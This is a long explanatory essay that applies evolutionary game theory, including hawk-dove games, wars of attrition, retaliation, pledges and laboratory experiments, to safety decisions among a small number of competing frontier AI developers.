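The stable share V/C describes a large population whose members meet at random and cannot tell each other apart. Evolutionary models of the AI race usually assume many developers too. *Evolutionary game theory* (Han, 2023), for instance, describes one with 100 development teams. But frontier AI has only a few developers. Each competes with nearly all the others, and everyone knows roughly who is ahead.

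### Five developers

Let five developers each meet the other four once, with V = 4 and C = 10 as before. Each developer follows the same policy against every rival. A reckless developer gets −3 from meeting a reckless rival and 4 from meeting a cautious one. A cautious developer gets 0 from meeting a reckless rival and 2 from meeting a cautious one.

V/C is 40%, so the mix should have two reckless developers. Each of these meets one reckless rival and three cautious ones, for an average of

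(−3 + 4 + 4 + 4)/4 = 2.25.

Each cautious developer meets two rivals of each kind and averages

(0 + 0 + 2 + 2)/4 = 1.

Reckless developers earn more than twice as much as cautious ones, but no developer would gain by switching. A reckless developer that turned cautious would get (0 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 = 1.5 instead of 2.25. A cautious developer that turned reckless would get (−3 − 3 + 4 + 4)/4 = 0.5 instead of 1.

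If developers copy whoever earns more, a cautious developer earning 1 sees a rival earning 2.25 and turns reckless. There are then three reckless developers, who each average 0.5. The two remaining cautious developers also average (0 + 0 + 0 + 2)/4 = 0.5, so the copying stops. The average over all five has fallen from 1.5 to 0.5, because three of the ten pairings are now clashes instead of one.

| Reckless developers | Each reckless one earns | Each cautious one earns | If developers look ahead | If developers copy the higher earner |
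|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2 | Number rises | Nobody to copy |
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 | Number rises | Number rises |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1 | Stays | Number rises |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Number falls | Stays |
| 4 | −1.25 | 0 | Number falls | Number falls |
| 5 | −3 | – | Number falls | Nobody to copy |

The two rules give different results because a developer never meets itself. When two developers are reckless, each faces only one reckless rival. A cautious developer that copies them will face two, so it can't earn what they were earning. Only a developer that looks ahead allows for this. In a population of thousands, one more reckless rival makes almost no difference, and both rules lead to a reckless share of V/C.

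With N developers, h of them reckless, the reckless earn more than the cautious by

(NV − (h − 1)C) / (2(N − 1)).

This is zero when the reckless share, h/N, equals V/C + 1/N. Copying therefore leads to about one more reckless developer than V/C implies, which is a large error in a field of five and a trivial one in a field of a hundred. For developers that look ahead, the stable number lies between (N − 1)V/C and one more than that. With V = 4 and C = 10, the two rules give:

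| Developers | Reckless, if they look ahead | Reckless, if they copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | Alternates between 2 and 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 |
| 100 | 40 | 41 |

With two developers, caution can survive if each weighs its own options, but not if each copies a more successful rival. If one is reckless and the other cautious, they earn 4 and 0. The cautious one would get −3 by fighting and the reckless one 2 by holding back, so neither gains by switching. But if the cautious developer copies its rival's success, it turns reckless too, and both end up at −3. Neither then sees a rival doing better, so neither switches back. Making clashes more damaging would not help, because the two don't clash until the cautious one has already turned reckless. For copying to leave at least one cautious developer in a larger field of N developers, the damage from a clash,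 C, has to exceed VN/(N − 2), where V is the prize. That threshold is three times the prize with three developers and 1.67 times with five.

In the field of five, the cautious developer that turns reckless lowers its own payoff by 0.5 and each reckless rival's by 1.75. Biologists call this spite, and Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, showed that evolutionary stability in a finite population favors it, more strongly the smaller the population. If developers randomize, comparing a lone deviator with the developers around it gives a stable probability of fighting of VN/(C(N − 2)). That is 67% for five developers and 50% for ten, compared with 40% in a very large population.

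The same logic applies to companies with market power. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, pointed out that a firm that gives up some profit becomes less likely to survive, but can still outlast its competitors if it hurts them more than itself. Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, applied Schaffer's definition of stability to small groups of countries. They found that countries would reject some peaceful divisions of a resource that they would accept if they cared only about their own payoffs.

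### How a strategy spreads between companies

Companies have no offspring, so whether a field of five ends up with two reckless developers or three depends on how strategies pass from one company to another. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) matched imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection.

Alchian expected a lot of imitation because managers can rarely calculate the best course of action. They can see which companies are succeeding, so they copy what those companies have in common. An AI developer deciding how much testing to do is in the same position. It can see a rival's release dates and often its revenue, but it can't see what it would have earned itself with less testing.

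Some laboratory evidence also supports the idea that rivals copy one another. In theory, identical firms that imitate the most profitable among them expand output until the price equals the cost of making one more unit, so they compete harder than far-sighted firms would. *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (2008) showed that this theory should fail if the firms' fixed costs differ even slightly, but reported that it still predicted the results of the experiments well.

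Bankruptcy works differently from copying. Alchian stressed that a company survives by making some profit, not the largest possible one. If zero in the five-developer table means breaking even, all five companies are profitable with two reckless developers, and none loses money with three. Only a fourth reckless developer would push the reckless companies into losses. Market exit alone would therefore not remove the cautious developers, although they earn less than half as much as the reckless. (If breaking even required a payoff of 1.25, it would.)

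Investors may have much the same effect as copying, since they tend to move money to the companies that earn more. A new entrant can look at the field before it chooses. A sixth developer joining two reckless and three cautious ones would average 1.2 whether it was reckless or cautious. If three of the five were already reckless, it would average −0.2 by being reckless and 0.8 by being cautious. Entry by well-informed founders thus moves the reckless share back towards V/C.

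Employees also carry strategies between companies. People who leave a company because it has become less careful can take their habits to a rival or start a new company, as the former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic did. Such departures can spread caution even when being cautious earns less. They can also leave the old company with fewer people who would object to cutting tests.

Alchian warned against reading too much into survival. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, through luck alone. A single cautious AI company that lasts a decade is likewise weak evidence that caution helps companies survive, especially if nobody counts the cautious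 companies that closed.

### Losing a strategy by chance

In a field of five developers, two of them reckless, three unlucky decisions are enough to eliminate caution. The others then have no cautious developer left to copy, even though a cautious developer would earn more than the rest.

Antal and Scheuring, in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, calculated how long such a loss takes. In their model, one individual at a time reproduces, with a probability proportional to its payoff, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen member of the population. One strategy eventually takes over. When a strategy spreads from a single individual to everyone in a population of N, it takes N(N − 1) steps on average if payoffs make no difference. If at least one of the two strategies is evolutionarily stable by itself, as in a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination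 game, the average time grows only about as fast as N ln N. In a hawk-dove game it grows exponentially with N, so a large population keeps its mix for practical purposes.

A small population has much less protection against losing its mix. With N = 2, one strategy takes over in two steps on average, whatever the payoffs are. Antal and Scheuring also found that, near the edge of the hawk-dove region, a population of modest size can lose its mix faster than it would if payoffs made no difference. An AI race is near that edge when the cost of a clash is only slightly larger than the prize.

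The five-developer example shows how steep the growth is. Suppose that a randomly chosen developer reviews its strategy by looking at one other, also chosen at random, and copies it with probability

1/(1 + e^(own payoff − other's payoff)).

A developer that compares itself with a rival earning 1.25 more copies that rival 78% of the time, and it still copies a rival earning 1.25 less 22% of the time. With V = 4, C = 10 and 40% of developers reckless at the start, the calculated average time until one strategy disappears is about 15 reviews per developer in a field of five, 420 in a field of ten and 30,000 in a field of twenty. If each company reviewed its strategy once a quarter, five companies would keep their mix for less than four years on average, and ten would keep it for about a century.

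With five developers, caution disappears first in 89% of cases. With ten, the two strategies are about equally likely to disappear first. With twenty, recklessness nearly always disappears first, because its 40% share is closer to zero than to 100%.

These times are for a market where no company enters or tries a different strategy. A new cautious company can restore the mix after caution has disappeared, so caution at the frontier may depend on how often such companies appear and can afford to compete.

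Small numbers also affect whether a mix consists of fixed types or of developers that randomize. *The Evolution of Strategy Variation*, a study of finite populations that includes the hawk-dove game, found in simulations that populations settle on a single randomizing strategy much less often than earlier work had reported. That is mildly encouraging for companies that want to be cautious all the time.

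### When some developers have more rivals than others

Suppose one of the five developers sells a general-purpose model and the other four sell specialist models for law, medicine, finance and education. Each specialist competes only with the general-purpose developer. V is still 4 and C is still 10.

If the general developer is reckless, all four specialists do better by being cautious, and the general developer then does best to stay reckless. If the general developer is cautious, all four specialists do better by being reckless, and the general developer then does best to stay cautious. So either one or four of the five developers are reckless, instead of two, and there are no clashes in either case.

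In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022) studied a related effect in much larger populations. They placed the safe and unsafe developers of the 2019 race model on networks, where each developer raced only against its neighbors, added up its payoffs from those races, and sometimes copied a neighbor that was doing better. On a square grid, the results were almost the same as when every developer raced against every other, whether each had four neighbors or eight.

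In short races on networks with a few highly connected "hubs", developers were unsafe much less often, including in much of the dilemma zone, where imitation normally makes them unsafe. Hubs were safer than other developers in the upper part of that zone. This is likely because a hub takes part in many races and so earns a high total payoff, which leads its neighbors to copy it. A safe hub gains from being copied, but a reckless hub's payoff falls because its neighbors become reckless rivals.

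The researchers then forced the best-connected developers, the hubs, to be safe whatever happened. In short races, this brought most of the improvement, and forcing less connected developers to be safe added little. In very long races, where income along the way matters more than the final prize, hubs left to choose tended to be unsafe. Yet forcing only the largest hub to be safe, one developer in a thousand, was usually enough to make the whole population safe. This also happened where the risk was so low that unsafe development would have been better for the developers as a group.

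Most of the benefit of hubs disappeared when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of rivals. The result therefore depends on whether companies copy the largest earner or the one that earns most per market. It is also less relevant to the frontier because the simulated populations had between 100 and 1,024 members. If five companies all compete with one another, the network is fully connected and its structure has no effect. Hubs might matter more in the wider industry if hundreds of smaller companies copy their safety practices from a few large ones. As in the 2019 model, the published shares of unsafe developers are averages over many runs, so an intermediate share does not necessarily mean that safe and unsafe developers coexisted.

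### Leaders and followers

Any two of the five developers could be the reckless pair, which makes ten possible arrangements. Each developer would rather be in the pair, earning 2.25, than outside it, earning 1. The payoffs leave open which two get the better places, but a difference among the developers that everyone can see might determine it.

Maynard Smith and Parker analyzed contests in which the two sides have recognizable roles, such as owner and intruder. When C is greater than V, these roles make the V/C mix unstable, even if they affect neither the prize nor the chance of winning a fight. The stable strategies are then to fight as owner and retreat as intruder, or the reverse.

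With V = 4 and C = 10, animals that follow the first rule and are equally often in each role average 2 against one another, because they win half of their contests and are never hurt. An animal that ignores roles and fights 40% of the time averages 0.8 against them, so this strategy cannot spread among them. In a population of such randomizers, a newcomer that follows the rule earns 1.2, the same as everyone else, but it does better whenever it meets another newcomer, so the rule can spread.

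Reinhard Selten proved in 1980 that this holds generally. *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts* (Selten 1988, a reprint of that work) shows that if two opponents always have different roles, an evolutionarily stable strategy never randomizes. Suppose leaders in a population fight 40% of the time. Fighting and yielding must work equally well for a leader, or leaders would drop the worse option. A newcomer that always fights when it leads therefore does as well as anyone. In the basic game, such newcomers lose out when they meet and injure each other. Here a leader meets only followers, so the newcomer doesn't face that disadvantage.

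For AI developers, coexistence then means dividing roles. In any contest between a leader and a follower, both know in advance which of them will be reckless and which cautious. If the five developers are ranked and the higher-ranked one always fights, the third is reckless towards the two below it and cautious towards the two above it. That company is neither cautious nor reckless overall, and the arrangement would be impossible if it had a single safety policy for all its products.

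In theory, either the leader or the follower can be the reckless one. Suppose the leader would win a clash with probability x. Under Maynard Smith and Parker's conditions, "the leader fights, the follower yields" is stable if C/V is above (1 − x)/x, and the reverse is stable if C/V is above x/(1 − x). At C/V = 2.5, both are stable if the leader would win less than 71% of clashes. Maynard Smith and Parker called the reverse rule paradoxical and doubted that it would often evolve. It may be less strange in AI, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model the leader slows down.

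Developers may also disagree about who is ahead, since one model can be better at writing software and another at science. Maynard Smith and Parker considered contestants of two sizes who judge correctly two times in three whether an opponent is larger, smaller or equal. If the larger one always wins a clash and C/V is 2.5, the stable strategy is to fight an opponent that seems smaller, yield to one that seems larger, and fight 4% of the time when the two seem equal. With these error rates, about 2% of contests end in a clash, some because of mistakes, compared with 16% in the basic mix.

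A role convention also depends on what would happen if somebody broke it. Parker and Rubenstein, in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, used "reserve strategy" for what an animal does when it actually fights. The reserve strategy has to be damaging enough to deter a challenge, but animals that keep to the convention normally don't show it. AI companies that had divided up their roles peacefully would likewise have little recent evidence of how damaging a clash would be, and a follower might underestimate the damage.

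Grafen raised a more serious objection, that some roles create permanent losers. He called these roles "divisive". If adult size settled contests, for example, the smallest animal would have to yield in every contest for the rest of its life. It would have little to lose by fighting, which lowers C, and the convention fails once C drops below V. Age is not divisive if the young yield to the old, since a young animal that avoids injury will be old one day.

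A company that expects never to lead is like the smallest animal in a group, which would have to yield in every contest. If yielding means never winning a major customer or raising another round of funding, the company may as well cut its safety work and gamble on catching up. A follower that expects to lead in a year or two has more to lose by gambling, so a convention that followers yield is more likely to last where the lead changes hands. But under that convention, each company is cautious only while it follows and reckless while it leads.

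## Adding rivals that respond and escalate in steps

Hawks and doves treat every opponent alike, but a company can watch what a rival does before responding, and it can escalate in steps. Both abilities change which strategies survive.

### A strategy that hits back

Three of the five strategies in the 1973 simulations of Maynard Smith and Price responded to the opponent:

- "Retaliator" fought harmlessly until its opponent attacked, and then attacked in return.
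- "Bully" attacked an opponent that did not hit back and retreated from one that kept attacking.
- "Prober-Retaliator" behaved like Retaliator, except that it occasionally tried an attack and pressed on if nothing came back.

Retaliator answers a rival's move with the same kind of move, while Bully does the opposite. Bully's approach works badly against a rival that hits back. When the two met, Bully averaged 11.9 points and Retaliator averaged 57.1. In a population of Retaliators, each Retaliator averaged 29 points and a Hawk averaged −18.1, so Hawks could not spread.

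*Game theory in biology* (Leimar and McNamara, 2023) suggests that the idea came from Cold War theories of deterrence, which Price knew well, and adds that other researchers soon questioned the numbers behind the 1973 result.

Retaliation also has limits. In the simulations, Retaliator scored −22.3 in a population of Hawks, the worst of the five strategies, so it could not begin to spread there. A retaliator must also survive the first attack to strike back. Each dangerous move had a 10% chance of causing serious injury, and Maynard Smith and Price noted that a 90% chance would favor striking first and make Hawk stable.

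### Doves among the retaliators

With V = 4 and C = 10, and ignoring who strikes first, the payoffs for three strategies are:

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove | Against a retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −3 | 4 | −3 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Retaliator** | −3 | 2 | 2 |

A hawk that enters a population of retaliators gets −3 while they get 2, so hawks don't spread. A dove gets 2, like everyone else, because doves and retaliators behave identically when nobody attacks. The share of doves can therefore drift upwards by chance.

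If d is the share of doves and the rest are retaliators, a hawk averages 4d − 3(1 − d), which exceeds 2 when d is above 5/7, or about 71%. In general, the threshold is C/(V + C).

Failed invasions by hawks also help the doves, because a dove retreats from a hawk unharmed, while a retaliator fights back and ends up worse off. Suppose that doves and retaliators are equally common and hawks suddenly make up 1% of the population. Under the replicator equation, the hawks die out, but by then the doves' share has risen by about half a percentage point.

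Once hawks have invaded, the retaliators disappear, and the population settles at the usual 40% hawks. A retaliator entering that mix would earn 0, while the others earn 1.2. Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues (1981), in *Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies*, analyzed the game with all five strategies and found that the population may return to retaliators and start the cycle again. Bullies make this possible by displacing the doves and then losing to retaliators.

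A developer that is always cautious therefore relies on others to deter recklessness, and its presence weakens that deterrent. In a field of five, a developer gains by turning reckless once three of its four rivals are always cautious, because it averages (4 + 4 + 4 − 3)/4 = 2.25, compared with 2 for holding back.

Even a few unconditional doves can make probing worthwhile. In the 1973 results, Prober-Retaliator scored 27.7 more than Retaliator against a Mouse, the unconditional dove, and only 2.1 less against a Retaliator. Probing therefore gave the higher average score once Mice exceeded 7% of the population.

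### What a false alarm does

Suppose a retaliator has a small probability m of mistaking a cautious opponent for a reckless one. This extension follows from the table, though it is not in the 1973 paper.

A dove opponent retreats and the retaliator takes the whole prize, so the retaliator averages 2 + 2m and the dove 2 − 2m. Another retaliator hits back, and the clash leaves each of them 5 worse off. Either can make the mistake, so two retaliators average about 2 − 10m.

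In a population of retaliators, doves now earn more than the retaliators. They spread until they make up about 80% of the population, where the two strategies earn the same. But hawks can invade once the share of doves is above five sevenths, so the population ends up at 40% hawks with no retaliators. The same happens for any C greater than V, because doves spread to a share of 1 − V/(2C), which is always above the threshold of C/(V + C).

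The error rate affects only how long doves take to spread. At an error rate of 1%, they take about 130 units of time to grow from 1% to five sevenths of the population. By comparison, the basic hawk-dove mix recovers from half of a small disturbance in 0.6 units.

Missing a real attack does less harm. If a retaliator fails to notice a hawk with probability n, and loses the prize without a fight when that happens, hawks can invade a population made up entirely of retaliators only when n is above five sevenths.

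Retaliators can survive false alarms if they end the resulting clashes quickly. With V = 4, they do better than doves as long as a mistaken clash does less than 1 unit of harm to each of them, instead of 5. An AI developer that releases a model after four weeks of testing instead of eight may have skipped tests or merely automated them. A rival that responds by cutting its own tests needs some way to restore them if it learns that the developer had only automated its tests.

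### Conditional safety in a race

In the 2019 race model of Han and colleagues, the "conditionally safe" strategy starts safe and then copies its rival, so it behaves much like a retaliator. In a short race, this strategy doesn't affect whether safety prevails.

A conditionally safe developer loses to an unsafe one because the unsafe one gets a head start. In the first round, the unsafe developer moves at speed 1.5 and its rival at speed 1. The rival then copies it and both move at 1.5, so the unsafe developer stays half a step ahead and takes the final prize. The response comes too late to change the outcome, as it does in a fight where the first blow usually injures.

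In a very long race, where income along the way matters most, copying helps. Suppose again that the market is worth 4 a round and safety costs 1, but that there is no chance of detection. Before accounting for setbacks, an unsafe developer earns 2.4 a round against an always-safe rival and 2 against a conditionally safe one. Against an unsafe developer, the always-safe rival earns 0.6 and the conditionally safe one earns 2. Starting from an even split with unsafe developers, the always-safe strategy prevails if the risk of a setback exceeds 64%, while the conditionally safe strategy prevails if it exceeds 25%.

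That second figure is probably too low. The published payoffs omit the losses a conditionally safe developer would suffer from setbacks after it turns unsafe. Including them raises the threshold to 50%, which is still lower than for unconditional safety. Because of this omission, the published payoffs also imply that at a setback risk of 25%, half the developers would be unsafe and half conditionally safe. This mix disappears when both face the same risk.

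A high chance of detection reverses the ranking, so a company that stays safe does better than one that copies an unsafe rival. If it copied the rival, the authorities or customers might catch them both.

### Pledging to hold back if others do

A pledge made before the race can avoid the head start. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model two developers that can agree to be safe. The agreement holds only if both accept it. A developer that refuses can be unsafe without being punished, but one that accepts and then cuts safety work faces a sanction that slows it down.

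In short races, this arrangement led to the better outcome for developers as a group at every level of risk. It made development safer in the dilemma zone than punishment alone did. When risk was so low that developers gained from being unsafe, they could decline to pledge, whereas a blanket penalty would have held them back.

The sanction has to hurt the violator more than the punisher. In one of the paper's examples, it reduces a violator's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, while punishing reduces the safe developer's speed from 1 to 0.7. The safe developer then makes up a one-round head start in two and a half rounds. In another example, punishing reduces the safe developer's speed from 1 to 0, so the violator pulls further ahead.

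The doves' weakness reappears in a strategy that keeps its pledges but leaves punishment to others. While nobody cheats, this strategy does as well as those that would punish. A regulator that imposes the sanction removes this problem, because deterrence no longer depends on how many developers are willing to punish cheats.

The promise "We will hold back if others do" also doesn't specify who goes first. If every company waits for the others to hold back, all of them race without breaking their word. The conditionally safe strategy solves this by playing safe in the first round, and the 2021 model solves it with an agreement before that round.

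To keep such a pledge, a developer must see how much safety work its rivals are doing. A release date shows only part of this, and a model that a company uses internally may show nothing. The developer must also discover a breach in time. With the speeds above and a race of 100 steps, a safe developer can still catch up with a violator if it discovers the breach within the first 36 rounds. After that, the violator finishes first despite the sanction. The developer must also distinguish a breach from an innocent increase in speed, because false alarms end restraint even among companies that all intend to keep the pledge.

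### Paying until somebody quits

Two reckless developers may fight a war of attrition, such as a price war, instead of suffering a sudden crash. In Maynard Smith's model, each side chooses the largest loss it will accept. The side with the lower limit quits when its losses reach that limit. Both sides have then lost the same amount, and the side with the higher limit takes the prize, V.

No single limit is stable. If everyone quits at the same point, a contestant that holds out slightly longer wins every time. Raising the limit does not solve the problem, because once it exceeds V/2, the average contestant loses more than it gains and would do better to quit at once.

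The stable solution is a spread of limits in which the density at x is

(1/V)e^(−x/V).

This is an exponential distribution with mean V. It works because, however long the contest has lasted, paying a further small amount δ brings a chance of δ/V that the rival quits during that time. The expected gain is δ/V × V = δ, exactly what it costs. Quitting and continuing are always equally good, and money already spent is irrelevant. (If defeat itself costs L, V + L replaces V.)

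The expected net payoff is zero. With V = 4, contestants are willing to spend 4 on average, but the contest ends at the lower of their two limits, which averages 2. Each side therefore spends an average of 2 for an even chance of winning 4. In about 14% of contests, both limits are above 4, and even the winner spends more than the prize is worth.

Contestants that quit early can thus coexist with persistent ones in a war of attrition. About 22% quit before their losses reach a quarter of the prize's value, and they do as well on average as the most persistent. As in the hawk-dove mix, each contestant's behavior may be fixed or vary from one contest to the next. But contestants gain nothing on average from competing, so a cautious developer that survives this way has no surplus to spend on safety.

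Maynard Smith also asked whether contestants should reveal how long they will continue. If false announcements carry no penalty, every contestant will claim that it will go on forever. If announcements are truthful and binding, an opponent can outlast anyone who names a low limit. He predicted that contestants would show the same intensity until they quit. In observed contests between Siamese fighting fish, the eventual winner and loser did behave alike until near the end. If AI companies compete in this way, a rival's current spending is little help in predicting when it will stop.

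### How large is each step?

A single clash imposes a fixed loss, which can be large enough to keep contestants out. In a war of attrition, they can always leave before taking the next small loss, so the prospect of loss never deters them from starting. Many contests fall between these two cases, and a simple extension connects the two models.

Suppose that at each step both sides choose whether to quit or continue. If both continue, each pays K and they face the same choice again. If only one quits, the other gets V, and if both quit, they share it. Let q be the probability of continuing and w the expected payoff at the start of a step. Then:

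Quitting: (1 − q)V/2

Continuing: (1 − q)V + q(w − K)

When the two are equally good, w equals the payoff from quitting, and the equation simplifies to

(1 − q²)V = 2Kq.

For V = 4, this gives:

| Each side pays per step, K | Chance of continuing | Average spent by each side | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 1.95 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 78% | 1.56 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 35% | 0.70 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 10% | 0.20 | 1.80 |

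Escalating in small steps gives almost the same result as a war of attrition. At K = 5, the two sides together lose 10 when both continue, and the chance of continuing is close to the 40% in the basic hawk-dove game. Contestants are more restrained when each escalation requires a large commitment.

Renting computing power by the month resembles the first row of the table. A multi-year contract worth tens of billions of dollars is a larger step and could deter a company that has not yet signed. After signing, the company may continue for longer because staying in costs little extra.

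A visible contract might also frighten rivals away. Maynard Smith and Price described male elephants in musth, a periodic state of extreme aggression in which a dark fluid runs down the face. Other elephants avoid them, and an elephant cannot fake the fluid. A half-built data center is also hard to fake, but it shows that a company is committed to growth, not that it is willing to skip safety tests.

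The war of attrition describes the extra spending that rivals force on each other better than the hawk-dove game does, as long as developers can adjust that spending month by month. Only large commitments or sudden losses, such as accidents, could produce a hawk-dove mix with a useful surplus.

### When animals fight to the death

When a honeybee colony replaces its queen, newly emerged queens fight until at most one is left. A queen that retreated would have no colony and no offspring. Male fig wasps also fight dangerously, and Leimar and McNamara report that the males' injuries are worse in species where fewer females emerge in each fig.

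Enquist and Leimar explained such cases in *The evolution of fatal fighting* (1990), using a model in which a fight ends when one side gives up or dies. In the model, fatal fighting between unrelated contestants can arise when the prize is worth more than a contestant's future. The hawk-dove game gives the same condition. A contestant that dies loses its whole future, so C equals the value of that future, and everyone fights when C is below V.

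Leimar and McNamara think future chances to breed explain restraint better than retaliation does. Animals avoid dangerous fights if they will have other chances to breed, but not if this is their only chance, whatever their opponents threaten. The 1973 simulations already pointed this way, since Hawk became the best strategy when an unhurt loser got the same payoff of −100 as an injured one.

In most fights, the weaker side can also learn that it is weaker before the fight becomes serious. Red deer stags roar, then walk side by side, and only then lock antlers. Contests last longest when the rivals are closely matched. AI developers can likewise compare models and revenue before deciding whether to escalate, and a clear gap should lead the weaker one to yield, provided that it gains something by yielding.

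### Does a winner-take-all race make desperados?

Grafen gave three conditions for the desperado effect, in which animals stop respecting a convention that always makes them lose. Territories must last for some time, animals must need a territory to breed, and vacant territories must be rare.

A race to build the last important AI system would meet all three conditions, because the winner's lead would be permanent, no other position would be worth much, and no new race would follow. Ordinary competition between AI companies meets them only weakly. Leads have changed hands within months, a company can make money from second place, and new markets keep opening. A developer that is behind could therefore be cautious one year and desperate the next if it came to believe the race was ending.

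McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, argue that when winning now improves a side's later position, open conflict becomes more likely as the future matters more. Their laboratory subjects also chose risky conflict more often in those conditions. Whether a valuable future encourages restraint therefore depends on who benefits from it. A good future for those who yield raises C, while a good future reserved for the winner raises V. A patient investor may then favor caution in an open market and recklessness in a final race.

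The comparison with bees also leaves out the possibility that a fight destroys both sides. Cronin and Monnin (2010) studied this risk in *Self-sacrifice in 'desperado' contests between relatives* because of how queens of the ant *Aphaenogaster senilis* behave. Later-born queens usually give way to the first-born without a fight, and the workers then kill the later-born queens. The queens are sisters, so the winner can pass on some of the genes she shares with the loser, but only if she survives.

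Let r be the value of a rival's victory as a fraction of the value of one's own, and d the probability that a fight kills both. Between equally strong contestants, the one that would otherwise lose should yield if

d > (1 − r)/(1 + r).

For full sisters, r is 0.75 and the threshold is one in seven.

For AI developers, r can stand for how much a company values a rival's safe success, which is one minus the "enmity" in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If the rival's AI might fail anyway, d is the proportion by which racing reduces the chance of success. A laggard that values a rival's success half as much as its own should yield once racing brings more than a one-in-three chance of destroying both. If it values the rival's success a tenth as much as its own, the threshold rises to 82%, and if it places no value on the rival's success, no risk short of certainty would justify yielding.

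## Comparing the prediction with experiments

A player who faces a reckless rival should tend to yield in a hawk-dove game but be reckless too in a coordination game. Laboratory experiments are a good way to test this prediction because the experimenter sets the payoffs and so knows which game the subjects are playing.

### Hawks and doves in the laboratory

Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, had students play the hawk-dove game itself. They set V at 12 and C at 18, and added 3 to every payoff:

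| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | 0 | 15 |
| **Dove** | 3 | 9 |

Seven of the eight sessions had 12 students and one had ten. Each session had 20 periods of two minutes. The two options had the neutral names A and B. Students could switch at any moment, and a screen showed them what they were earning and how many of their opponents were choosing each option. The computer picked everyone's first choice at random.

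In half of the periods, each student played against everyone else in the room. Theory predicts two thirds hawks in this case. In the other periods, the computer divided the room into two fixed halves, and students played only against the other half. The halves then act as two roles, so one half should become all hawks and the other all doves. Nobody told the students which arrangement they were in.

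| At the end of a period | One group: predicted | One group: observed | Two halves: predicted | Two halves: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of hawks | 67% | 69% | 50% | 58% |
| Difference in hawk share between the halves | 21 points, by chance | 23 points | 100 points | 60 points |
| Earnings, as a share of the maximum | 56% | 55% | 100% | 77% |

When all the students were in one group, the share of hawks reached two thirds within seconds and stayed close to it. When they were split into two halves, the roles separated only partly, but they were still separating when the periods ended. Most students in the dovish half yielded, even though full separation would give them a payoff of 3 and the others 15.

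Chance had some influence on which half became the hawks. The roles from the end of the previous period returned in 17 of 19 periods when the random first choices clearly favored them, but in only 9 of 20 when those choices clearly favored the reverse.

Players also took time to yield. At the start of a period in which they were split into two halves, the share of hawks rose to two thirds or more, and it began to fall only after 10 or 15 seconds. Oprea and colleagues suspect the delay came from short-lived "vendettas", in which each side punishes the other for fighting. AI developers could likewise go through a period of damaging clashes before any of them gave way.

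Most students specialized in one option, which fits a population of fixed types better than one of randomizers. The group result is weak evidence that players looked ahead rather than copied the highest earner. By the formulas for small groups, 12 players who look ahead should settle at eight hawks and 12 copiers at nine, and the observed 69% works out to 8.3. But careless switching would also pull a group of copiers below nine.

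*Fairness and reciprocity in the Hawk-Dove Game* (Neugebauer, Poulsen and Schram, 2008) found little reciprocity, and many subjects acted in their own interest. People therefore do not seem to respond to aggression with aggression out of habit.

### When rivals belong to two groups

Real competitors usually face rivals from both their own group and another. An American AI developer, for instance, competes with both American and Chinese companies. Benndorf, Martinez-Martinez and Normann (2016) modeled this mix with a parameter κ, the share of a player's contests that are against the other group. They found three ranges of κ with different outcomes and explored them in a continuous-time experiment.

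The replicator equation predicts that, with V/C at two thirds, both groups settle at two thirds hawks as long as κ is below one half. When κ is between one half and two thirds, one group becomes all hawks and the other remains mixed. When κ is above two thirds, one group becomes all hawks and the other all doves. A visible difference such as nationality would therefore divide developers into hawks and doves only if they competed mostly with the other group.

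What players can see may matter as much as whom they meet. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2021), in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*, note that the displays in both experiments showed exact payoffs, which helps players find the better reply. In their model, players judge from a few past contests, and for some values of V/C both groups may stay mixed and continue to clash. They predict the same for subjects who see only their own opponent. An AI developer has seen few races and knows little about its rivals' profits, so its situation may be closer to this one than to that of the students with live charts.

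### People in an AI race

The human experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* used the payoffs analyzed earlier. Participants came from an online recruitment site, and each represented a technology company in a single race against one other person. After every round, the two players saw each other's moves, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. A race had at least five rounds, and from the fifth onward each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

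A player who was always unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% risk of a setback, depending on the version. Only players who won or tied for first place faced this risk.

The experimenters registered two main expectations in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected people to play more safely at a risk of 90% than at 60%, but about 56% of moves were unsafe in both versions. They also expected people's willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, to predict unsafe play, but it did not.

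The experimenters added the 10% version after seeing the first results, and 64% of moves in it were unsafe. (One caption in the paper reverses the difference between versions, but the averages and regressions are consistent with each other.) The lower risk may not fully explain the difference, because the experimenters ran the versions in different months and recruited from different populations. South Africans made up 69% of participants in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version.

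The better-known findings come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onward. The odds that a player made an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. A player who made unsafe moves half the time after a rival's safe move would therefore make them about 70% of the time after an unsafe one.

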